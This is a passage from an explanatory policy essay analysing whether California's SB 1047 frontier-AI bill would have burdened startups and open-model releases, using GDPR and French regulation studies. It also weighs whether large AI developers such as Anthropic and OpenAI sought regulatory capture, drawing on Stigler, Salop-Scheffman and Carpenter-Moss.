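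If those savings were as large as Zuckerberg believed, the bill's civil penalties of up to 10 percent of computing costs for a first violation were unlikely to change Meta's mind. Damages were a greater threat because the bill didn't cap them, and several of the critical harms it described began at $500 million. Meta would have had to weigh a steady commercial benefit against a small chance of an enormous judgment. Understanding AI expected Meta's lawyers to advise against publishing covered models.

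Meta's decision to withhold models from Europe, which Lofgren cited, is evidence that regulation can affect its releases. But Meta withheld those models from only one region, and it published Llama 3.1 405B the same month. Meta is based in California, so avoiding a law there would have required a more drastic change of plans.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no company that has since stopped publishing its weights did so to comply with it. Companies have other reasons to close their models. Understanding AI suggested in 2024 that training might become so expensive that not even Zuckerberg could afford to give the results away. If that happened, startups would lose the largest open models with or without a safety law, and the bill would have been responsible only for releases it delayed or prevented before then.

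Reflection AI published Beam 1.0 when SB 53 was already law, which is limited evidence that a state law on frontier models does not necessarily drive open developers away. However, SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047 would have been, so Reflection's choice is a poor guide to how Meta would have responded to SB 1047.

### Two startups

Suppose a startup sorts insurance claims with a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 405B on its own servers, and Meta announces that it will not publish its next model. The startup can keep using its copy, since Meta cannot recall it. If it wants something better, it can fine-tune another open model. At the proportion in Howard's example, fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 at $2 an hour. The staff time to test the new version would probably cost more. Meta's decision would be an inconvenience the startup could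 survive, because sorting claims does not require the most advanced model.

Suppose another startup looks for security flaws in power companies' computer networks. Its customers don't allow it to send their data to an outside AI provider or to use Chinese models, so it needs an American model that it can run on the customers' own machines. An older copy becomes less useful every year, because attackers use newer models to find flaws that the old one misses. If no American company publishes its best weights, the startup has no good substitute. It could negotiate a private license, but then it would depend on a single supplier that might also be a competitor.

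SB 1047's tests would also have mattered most for the second startup. It wants a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and a developer might have had to withhold the weights because of that ability.

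## Whether compliance costs favor large firms

A startup that trained a covered model would have had to pay for its own tests, audits and lawyers. The usual complaint about such costs, summed up in Midha's phrase "regressive tax," is that small and large companies pay similar amounts, so the small ones give up a bigger share of their budgets. The $100 million threshold would have spared most startups this problem, but a developer's costs would have jumped as soon as it crossed that threshold.

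### A fixed cost with an exemption

A fixed cost stays about the same however large the business is. Lawyers need roughly as long to write a safety protocol for a $150 million model as for a $1 billion one. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with SB 1047 costs a developer $2 million a year.

| Developer | Training budget | Yearly compliance cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt startup | $50 million | $0 | 0% |
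| Frontier challenger | Just over $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| Large laboratory | $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2% |

The challenger pays ten times as large a share in compliance costs as the large laboratory does, which is the disadvantage the bill's opponents had in mind. But the exempt startup pays nothing, so it gains a slight advantage over both.

Two percent is a small addition to the cost of training a large model. For a training run of 10^26 operations, or about 69 million chip-hours, adding $2 million is equivalent to raising the price of a chip-hour by three cents. Epoch AI's price range for a single large model, $1.90 to $2.20, was ten times as wide. If the duties cost $20 million, the equivalent increase would be 29 cents, and a challenger would have a much better reason to complain.

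The challenger's disadvantage could be larger than the table shows, because the comparison should count only what the law adds to each company's existing costs. The California State Assembly committee that called the bill's requirements "not onerous" reasoned partly that developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. If a large laboratory already spends $1.5 million a year on such work, the law adds $500,000, or 0.05 percent of its budget, while a newcomer starting from nothing pays the full 2 percent. However, the bill required developers to publish redacted protocols, which a newcomer could have used as templates.

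Some compliance costs would have risen in proportion to the cost of training the model. If safety tests used computing worth 1 percent of the training run, they would cost $1 million for a $100 million model and $10 million for a $1 billion model. The cost of delay is harder to classify. A large company whose new model is a month late can keep selling its old ones, but a startup with only one product still has to pay its staff while it waits.

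### Stopping short of the threshold

An exemption with a strict cutoff gives some companies a reason to stay small. Under SB 1047, raising spending on computing from $99 million to $101 million could have taken a developer from having none of the main duties to having all of them. This example uses $100 million for simplicity, but at 2024 prices the cutoff was closer to $139 million, because a model also had to exceed 10^26 operations.

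How many developers would have limited their spending to $100 million to avoid the bill's requirements depends on how much extra computing was worth to them. Suppose each 1 percent increase in computing adds the same amount to a model's commercial value, so that each further dollar adds slightly less. A developer that would spend $120 million without the law then saves $20 million by stopping at $100 million, but gives up about $21.9 million in value. This net loss of $1.9 million is slightly less than the $2 million cost of complying, so the developer stops at $100 million. A developer that would have spent $150 million loses almost $11 million by stopping there, so it complies.

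The same assumption gives the largest planned run that a developer would cut back to $100 million:

| Compliance cost over the model's life | Largest run the developer would cut back |
|---|---|
| $2 million | $121 million |
| $6 million | $137 million |
| $20 million | $170 million |

Even a modest compliance cost could therefore persuade a developer to shrink its model by a sixth. But few developers would be planning a run of that size. Epoch AI found that spending on the largest models grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. A company whose spending rose that fast would have only about a one-in-five chance of planning a run between $100 million and $121 million as it grew.

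Evidence from France suggests that companies respond to such thresholds. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used tax and patent records for 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms holding patents generally rose with firm size but dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

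Firms near the threshold might have differed from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Firms usually patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7 percent.

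SB 1047 also had a sharp threshold, but the 5.7 percent figure doesn't apply to it. The French rules affected a very large number of ordinary firms, while only a handful of AI developers would have been near $100 million. The French burden also kept growing with payroll, so it discouraged firms from expanding even past 50 employees. SB 1047's paperwork would have grown much less, so a developer already past the threshold would have had little reason to stop expanding.

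The French rules reduced only patents for small improvements, which suggests that SB 1047 would have affected the most ambitious startups least. A firm that was going to cross the regulatory threshold anyway had reason to attempt something big enough to make crossing worthwhile. A challenger planning a $500 million model would have been in a similar position. The company most likely to hold back would have been one deciding whether to extend a training run from $95 million to $110 million for a slightly better model.

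A developer could also have stayed under the bill's threshold without building a worse product. The bill counted only computing used for training, so a company could have spent more on data, staff, or letting the finished model compute for longer before it answered.

### What the duties might have cost

The $2 million figure is only an illustration, and neither side offered a well-supported estimate of compliance costs. The Assembly committee gave three reasons for considering the requirements light, none of which was a cost estimate: the cost threshold, the overlap with existing guidelines and practice, and the limits on the shutdown rule.

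Opponents had an economic study by the consulting firm Encina Advisors, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce hosts on its website. The firm concluded that the bill would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industry to close or leave the state. It did not estimate what any company would pay to comply, and it described the potential loss to the state as difficult to quantify. The forecast rested mainly on uncertainty about liability, which the firm illustrated with Midha's questions about whether salaries and data counted toward the $100 million. The June draft had already answered those questions by basing the figure on the market price of cloud computing.

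The study also reports that the state's capital gains taxes rose 32 percent, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, when the increase was 132 percent. Its figures do show how much California had at stake, since AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion in funding in 2023, more than half the world total. But they don't show how much of the industry the bill would have driven away.

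Fiscal analyses by the legislature's staff contain firmer numbers, but for the state's costs rather than the companies'. In an August 2025 analysis of SB 53, as amended that July, the California Legislature reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for consultants and a staff of eight attorneys, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend another $2.5 million, but that was for planning CalCompute.

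A developer that needed a team like the department's to handle its paperwork might also pay about $2 million a year. Encina Advisors put the average 2023 wage in the California research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic at $215,968, so eight employees at that wage would earn about $1.7 million before benefits. A company just over the threshold might manage with fewer. It would also need people who can test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and they probably earn far more than the average.

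Developers would still have had plenty of compliance work after writing the protocol. They would have had to report each new deployment to the attorney general within 30 days and consider guidance from federal standards bodies, according to thezvi's list of duties. They would also have had to keep unredacted copies of their protocols and audit reports for as long as a model was available and for five years afterward, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. That requirement would have applied even to a startup that released one covered model and then withdrew it.

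The cost of the yearly audit is the hardest to estimate, because an auditor would have had to learn how each developer tested its models, and standards for such tests were still unsettled. A first audit would probably have cost more than later ones, which favors companies that have already been through one.

The August amendments removed one regressive charge by dropping the Frontier Model Division. The June draft would have let the division charge fees to cover its costs, including a fee for each certification. If the division had cost $2 million a year and five developers had split that cost equally, each would have paid $400,000, regardless of its size.

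Other AI bills make poor comparisons with SB 1047. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes a fiscal estimate for AB 1018, a California bill on bias in automated decisions. Under that estimate, state and local agencies would have faced millions of dollars in costs because they use automated decision systems. A law like this spreads its costs over everyone who uses AI, including application startups, while SB 1047's main duties did not.

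### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits are harder to budget for than paperwork because a company can only guess at their cost. SB 1047's main civil penalty would have been less regressive than its paperwork requirements because the maximum penalty rose with the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

Damages from a cyberattack would not have depended on the size of the company that trained the model. If the bill had added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a developer would have to pay $500 million, the average cost would have been $500,000 a year. A trillion-dollar company could have paid such a judgment out of its profits, while a startup with $200 million in assets would have gone bankrupt.

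This can make the risk cheaper for the startup's owners, who can lose no more than the company has. At the same odds, their average loss is $200,000 a year, and the victims bear the rest. A founder might still lose the whole company, but the limit on losses means that potential damages don't always weigh more heavily on small firms than on large ones. Ordinary negligence law already applied to developers of every size, so only the added risk counts here.

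Insurance can replace a small chance of a ruinous loss with a yearly premium. Insurers would have had no history of claims under SB 1047 to base premiums on, so they would probably have charged extra for the uncertainty or refused to cover the largest losses. A large company can pay losses from its own reserves instead, but a startup may need a policy because its investors or customers insist on one.

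### Whether investors would have pulled back

Investors might have avoided a startup because of the bill even if the startup's compliance costs were small. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people rights over their personal data and restricts how companies may collect and share it. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began to enforce it on May 25, 2018.

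The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old and 34 percent for early-stage deals. The decline was largest in the first six months.

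Comparing Europe with the United States may exaggerate Europe's loss. If 10 of 100 European deals move to an American market that also had 100, Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals but now has 18 percent fewer than the United States. However, comparing Europe with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, gave similar results, so such shifts probably don't explain the whole decline.

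A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98 percent, which was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals alongside European ones. This suggests that part of the problem was that an unfamiliar law was hard to understand from far away. That might have been less of a problem with SB 1047, because so much of the money for Californian AI startups comes from nearby firms.

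For most startups, the main difference between the GDPR and SB 1047 is which companies they cover. The GDPR applied even to a two-person company if it handled Europeans' personal data, so the company's investors had to ask whether the product was legal. An investor in a startup with a $5 million training budget could have quickly determined that SB 1047's main duties would not apply.

The comparison with the GDPR is closer for a new company trying to build frontier models. Jia and colleagues attribute investors' caution partly to vague standards that no court had yet tested. They also point to young companies' dependence on large platforms, many of which announced how they would comply only around the day the law took effect. "Reasonable care" would have been just as untested for AI models, and courts could have compared a newcomer's protocol with those of larger laboratories. A 26 percent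 drop in funding would be serious for companies that need billions of dollars. But the GDPR also reduced what many startups could earn from data, which SB 1047 would not have done, so the drop would probably have been smaller even for these companies.

The timing of the drop weakens another of the opponents' arguments, that investors would avoid small startups because the bill might cover them one day. Companies knew in 2016 that the GDPR was coming, yet *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the journal article by Jia, Jin and Wagman, reports "considerably lesser effects" before the law took effect in 2018. If investors reacted weakly to duties that were certain and two years away, they would probably have reacted even less to duties that a startup might face in five years if it did very well. However, deals for companies that sold to consumers had already fallen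 significantly before 2018.

### Whether fewer companies would have started

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They reported that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent.

"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" explains the fall in new apps with a simple model. A developer launches an app if it expects revenue to exceed the cost of development. The GDPR raised the cost and lowered the revenue, so developers dropped projects that had barely seemed worthwhile. But nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so some future successes disappeared along with the failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much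 as the total.

Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had caused much of the drop. Google had begun removing outdated apps and those that broke its privacy rules, and its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. The objection is strong, because a law that drove a third of apps out of business should have visibly affected Apple's store too.

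Janßen and colleagues' October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers avoids this problem. One in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. When asked about the difficulties of compliance, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens and 48 percent additional costs. The survey left out developers who had already quit, so it may understate the harm. It is still better evidence that compliance costs can stop small companies from launching products than the count of missing apps is.

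Most of those developers would have been exempt under a law like SB 1047. An app maker with three employees needed legal advice about the GDPR and sometimes a data protection officer, but under SB 1047 it would have needed neither to build its product on someone else's AI model. The maximum fines also differed. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a company with €5 million in revenue could be fined up to four times its yearly sales.

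The point about unpredictable success does carry over. Only a few companies try to compete with the largest laboratories in any given year, and investors can't be sure which of them will do well. If SB 1047 had discouraged one of them, the market might have lost a minor company or one that would have become as successful as Anthropic. A small effect on the number of challengers could therefore matter a great deal for competition, although a company that can raise $1 billion is unlikely to give up because of $2 million a year in paperwork.

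### Whether customers would have chosen larger suppliers

Regulation can also help large companies by changing which vendors customers choose. A website typically uses outside vendors to place its ads, count its visitors and host its videos. Under the GDPR, a website takes a legal risk when it shares its visitors' data with these vendors, so it has reason to keep the ones it trusts most and drop the rest.

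In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside vendors. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors' servers the site contacted. One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. The vendor market had also become 17 percent more concentrated, mostly because Google and Facebook lost less business than smaller vendors.

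By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared for vendors as a whole, but advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues caution that their results for the first week are more reliable than those for the end of the year, because the use of vendors had been growing for years and they had no clean comparison group. Websites may also have gone back to their old vendors because European regulators issued few fines in 2018.

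Other studies differ on who lost. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) reports that websites removed, on average, about two trackers (code that follows visitors) belonging to large providers and almost none belonging to small ones, and that concentration did not increase. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), which covers 6,387 websites, reports that weekly visits were down 4.88 percent after three months and 10.02 percent after eighteen. The losses were concentrated among the smallest sites, though nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors. Overall, there is some evidence that the GDPR helped large companies, but the findings are mixed, and the effect depended on the market and on how long researchers followed it.

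SB 1047 would have given customers much less reason to switch. A website can be held responsible for how its vendors handle data, but the bill would not have imposed duties on an application startup for its choice of model, and it barred developers from shifting their liability to customers. A bank might still have preferred a model that had passed an outside audit. That preference would have helped covered developers of every size against exempt ones. An exempt startup could have responded by paying for a voluntary audit, taking on one of the bill's costs without being covered by it.

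### SB 53's first year

Some developers have had to comply with a California law on frontier AI, SB 53, since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They risk fines of $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025).

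Their spending on this would be, at best, a rough minimum for the cost of complying with SB 1047. SB 53 left out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including the yearly outside audits and the shutdown rule, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, whose cost the Department of Justice estimated, still included audits, starting in 2030. Spending under SB 53 also can't show how much SB 1047's liability rules would have cost, because SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains.

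The companies' public filings don't reveal what they cost to prepare. Large laboratories had safety policies before the law existed, and may have done much of the work behind a 2026 framework anyway. A useful estimate would have to separate the cost of that work from the costs the law added, and include companies that pay a lawyer only to learn that they are exempt. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies that develop or merely deploy frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

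An effect on startup funding or entry would be even harder to detect. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, about as long as the post-GDPR period that Jia, Jin and Wagman studied. But they could compare American companies, most of which did not have to comply, with thousands of European companies that did. SB 53's revenue test exempts nearly all startups from its main duties. Any effect on those startups would have to come through their suppliers or investors, and investment in AI rises and falls for many other reasons.

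SB 53's revenue test also limits the share of a company's revenue that fixed compliance costs can take. If the law's main duties cost $2 million a year, a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold would spend at most 0.4 percent of its revenue on them. It could have avoided the cost only by keeping its revenue below the threshold.

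## Whether the bill served the large developers

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would give large developers a regulatory moat, an advantage a company gains when rules burden its rivals more than itself. Some suspected that these developers wanted one. Chamber of Progress quoted a critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry, or some of its firms, to turn regulation to their own benefit at the public's expense. A law can create a moat that nobody planned, so evidence of a moat alone does not show capture.

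### Why companies sometimes want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. In his account, established companies often want control over who may enter their market more than anything else the state can offer. They prefer it to a cash subsidy, which would attract newcomers who take a share of the money. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had also fallen for decades, even though the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year.

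Stigler accepted that some rules hurt the industry they regulate, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he considered them exceptions. He also observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. SB 1047's exemption for models that cost less to train fits this observation better than it fits his main theory.

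A company can also profit from regulation that keeps no competitor out of the market. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out that a company loses money at first when it cuts its prices to ruin a competitor, and may never recover it. If it can raise the competitor's costs instead, the competitor produces less, and the company can immediately charge more or sell more. A mandatory product standard could raise competitors' costs while adding almost nothing to those of a company that already meets it.

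Their model has one dominant company and many small rivals. If the standard doesn't affect what customers want to buy, the dominant company profits from it when:

increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)] > increase in the dominant company's average cost

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and m is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy d percent less and the small rivals produce s percent more. If d is 1 and s is 2, a company with half the market gains when its rivals' marginal costs rise by more than twice as much as its own average cost. A company with 80 percent of the market gains only if they rise by more than three and a half times as much, because its rivals are too small to have much effect on the price.

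Companies rarely ask for such rules in their own name. Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the customers. Yandle had reviewed federal regulations for the government and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get costly rules removed. His theory gives a reason to look for commercial interests behind a moral campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign is mistaken.

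### What would count as capture

Stigler thought economists should work out a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They set a stricter standard with three requirements:

- a definition of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong
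- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

For them, neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture. They admit that their standard will miss some real cases, because companies rarely leave records of intending to harm the public. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them.

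These theories suggest asking who sought SB 1047, who would have gained from it, whether rivals would have borne more of its cost, and whether the public would have lost.

### Where the large developers stood

Advocacy groups sought the bill, and most of the large developers that took a public position opposed it. The California State Assembly named TechNet, a trade association, among the main opponents. TechNet's members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, according to The Nation (2024). Membership is only weak evidence of a company's view, since Anthropic later took a different position from TechNet's.

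The companies' own letters are better evidence. According to The Markup, Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta objected mostly to the bill's effect on open models. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, but one of its lobbyists told The Nation that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law.

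OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21, after the last major amendments. It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters.

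OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024). After the legislature passed it, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked Newsom to veto it. They objected to "unrealistic guarantees", to liability "regardless of culpability" and to what they called "industry-killing" checks on cloud customers.

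This is a strange record for an industry that wanted the bill to pass. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, an essay from that summer, asked critics who had predicted a permanent monopoly for OpenAI and other large companies whether they would now withdraw that prediction.

The large developers' opposition to the bill does not rule out that it would have protected them from competition, because a company can oppose a law that would help it against its rivals. Suppose a law costs a laboratory $5 million a year but discourages a challenger that would have taken $3 million of its annual profits. The laboratory is $2 million worse off and fights the law, although the law has reduced competition. The companies' opposition therefore suggests that they expected to lose overall, but not whether the bill would have shielded them from rivals. It is much stronger evidence against regulatory capture,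 in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit, since a company that pays lobbyists to defeat a bill is not trying to get it passed.

Another reply is that the laboratories had made the bill possible. Fortune (2024) recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for regulation in May 2023, and that Anthropic's chief executive told the Senate about catastrophic risks that July. California lawmakers could reasonably have taken such warnings as an invitation to legislate. But a company that asks for regulation may want a different bill from the one it gets. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) tries to explain why companies that had asked for rules opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's letter suggests that its leaders did not think the bill would protect the company, even if they had hoped for a law that would.

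The companies also had reasons for opposing the bill that had little to do with startups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that technology companies feared liability because they were not used to it. The bill would also have let employees report dangerous models to the state even if no law had been broken, and Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about that in their long letters. Opponents talked instead about the harm to startups and other small businesses. Yandle's theory fits this side of the debate too, with startups as the sympathetic cause and large companies as the commercial interest. Many founders, though, had worries of their own about the bill.

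### What Anthropic asked for

Among the large developers, the argument for regulatory capture is strongest for Anthropic, which tried to change the bill and largely succeeded. In its July letter, Anthropic said it would not support the existing draft but would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it listed. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the result.

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core". Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not decide the protocol's contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent catastrophes, so a state agency might well require the wrong precautions.

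| Anthropic's main requests in July | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Drop the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Delete the rules on uniform prices | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties | Adopted |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Adopted |
| Before any harm, enforce only the duties to have a protocol, follow it and be honest about it, except when catastrophe is imminent | Partly adopted; the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
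| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted, without the 10 percent rule |
| Let the state raise the thresholds but not lower them | Not adopted for the operation counts |
| Delete the checks on cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |

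Several of these requests would have helped smaller companies as much as Anthropic. Anthropic warned that the Frontier Model Division might end up harming "the startup ecosystem". An agency that could only raise the thresholds could not have extended the law to cheaper models. The 10 percent rule would also have protected startups. Grok-3 cost roughly $640 million by the estimate used earlier, so under that rule a startup could have spent up to $64 million fine-tuning such a model before it took on a developer's duties. At $2 per chip-hour, the limit in the final bill was about $42 million.

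Anthropic's request to delete the pricing language is harder to defend as helping startups. Anthropic was right that pricing had nothing to do with catastrophes, but it sells access to its models, so it had a commercial interest in the deletion.

Critics could make a subtler argument, that the standard of care would have favored Anthropic. Anthropic described its safety policy as the first in the industry and wanted courts, after a disaster, to compare developers' protocols with best practice. Best practice would probably have looked a lot like what Anthropic already did, so the company would have met the standard at little extra cost while its competitors had to catch up, as with Salop and Scheffman's product standard. In August, Anthropic complained that some companies still had no such policy and that others were vague about theirs, and it wanted the law to spread its approach "across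 the industry".

However, some of the competitors with the most catching up to do were large companies, and exempt startups would have had no catching up to do. Anthropic also asked that developers publish their protocols, which a newcomer could copy, and that they be free to decide what the protocols contained. Detailed requirements and a powerful agency to enforce them would have been more useful to a company that wanted to use the law against newcomers, and Anthropic tried to remove both.

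A more plausible charge is that Anthropic weakened the bill. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture if companies deliberately make a regulation less strict than the public interest requires. Anthropic's proposals would have reduced the state's power to act before a disaster, limited whistleblowers' protections and given developers longer to report incidents. Whether weakening the bill would have harmed the public depends on whether the agency would have required sensible precautions, which nobody can now find out. Even if the public would have been harmed, this would have been weak capture, since the amended bill still put more duties on Anthropic than it would have had without a law.

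On August 21, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the earlier version and the one it had suggested. Anthropic believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It thought compliance was feasible for "companies like ours" and that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones.

The letter did not ask the governor to sign the bill, and it listed the company's remaining concerns. One was that the Government Operations Agency could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would check compliance with vague phrases such as "reasonable care", so prescriptive rules might return through the audits. Another was that the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. If the company had obtained the bill for its own benefit, it would probably have praised it more warmly.

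### Would rivals have paid more?

Under Salop and Scheffman's formula, large developers had little to gain from SB 1047 at the expense of most startups, because the bill's thresholds exempted them. If a large developer had tried to raise its prices for work that a smaller model does well, those startups could have undercut it.

Frontier challengers are the only startups to which the formula might apply. The formula depends on rivals' marginal costs, but a safety protocol costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a million, so a challenger would have had no reason to charge each customer more because of it. The $2 million yearly compliance cost in the previous section's illustration therefore does not meet the formula's condition, even though it took ten times as large a share of a challenger's training budget as of a large laboratory's.

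Large developers would therefore have gained mainly if the fixed costs had driven a challenger out of the market or kept it from entering, a possibility Salop and Scheffman allow for. Paperwork alone would probably not have had that effect, but a long delay to a challenger's only product or investors' fear of a huge judgment might have. The model also has only one dominant company, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI compete with one another. They would have shared the benefit if a challenger had given up, so none of them had much reason to pay for a law that would make one quit.

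### Would the public have lost?

A rule can favor large companies and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory to allow for this. Large drug companies can afford the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, and its costs led many smaller banks to close. These effects don't show that the public would be better off without the rules.

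Judging SB 1047 this way means weighing its cost against the disasters it might have prevented. Suppose it had covered five developers that each spent $2 million a year on compliance, and the state had spent another $2 million a year, for a total of $12 million. The law would have justified that cost if it had reduced the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster, the smallest financial loss the bill treated as critical, by 2.4 percentage points. For a $50 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.024 percentage points would have been enough.

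These figures leave out what the public would lose if the law discouraged a challenger or led a developer to withhold an open model, and those losses could be much larger than the paperwork costs. They also leave out the deaths that the bill was mainly meant to prevent. Whether someone thinks the bill was worth a small loss of competition will depend on how likely they think it is that AI might soon help terrorists build weapons. Disagreement about that danger explains more of the argument about capture than either side usually admitted.

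### Licensing and disclosure

Most of Stigler's strongest examples involve a license or something similar. An airline could not fly a new trunk route until the Civil Aeronautics Board agreed, and existing airlines had a strong incentive to persuade the board to refuse. A newcomer had to wait and pay lawyers until the board decided.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) stressed in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that SB 1047 had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

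The bill went further than disclosure, since the attorney general could have asked a court to block an unreasonably dangerous release. A newcomer could still have released its model unless the state convinced a judge to stop it, whereas a licensing system would have required the newcomer to convince a regulator first. A rival that wanted to block the release would have had to persuade the attorney general to sue.

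If the bill had come to work more like a licensing system, it would most likely have been through the audits. If the state had approved only very demanding audit standards, and few firms had been able to conduct audits that met them, a challenger might have struggled to find an auditor. But the challenger would not have needed a favorable audit before releasing a model, and Anthropic noted that developers did not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

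A law that only requires companies to publish their plans leaves even less room to exclude rivals. Under such a law, careless developers can face embarrassment and dishonest ones can face punishment, but officials cannot keep an honest newcomer out of the market. Calls for licensing from the heads of large laboratories would therefore deserve more suspicion than calls for disclosure, even if the same people made both and gave the same reasons.

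### Safety groups and auditors

Groups other than large developers could also have gained from the bill. Carpenter and Moss note that activists can capture regulation too, if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does. Anyone who accuses activists of capture would have to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other interest group, which includes showing that the public lost.

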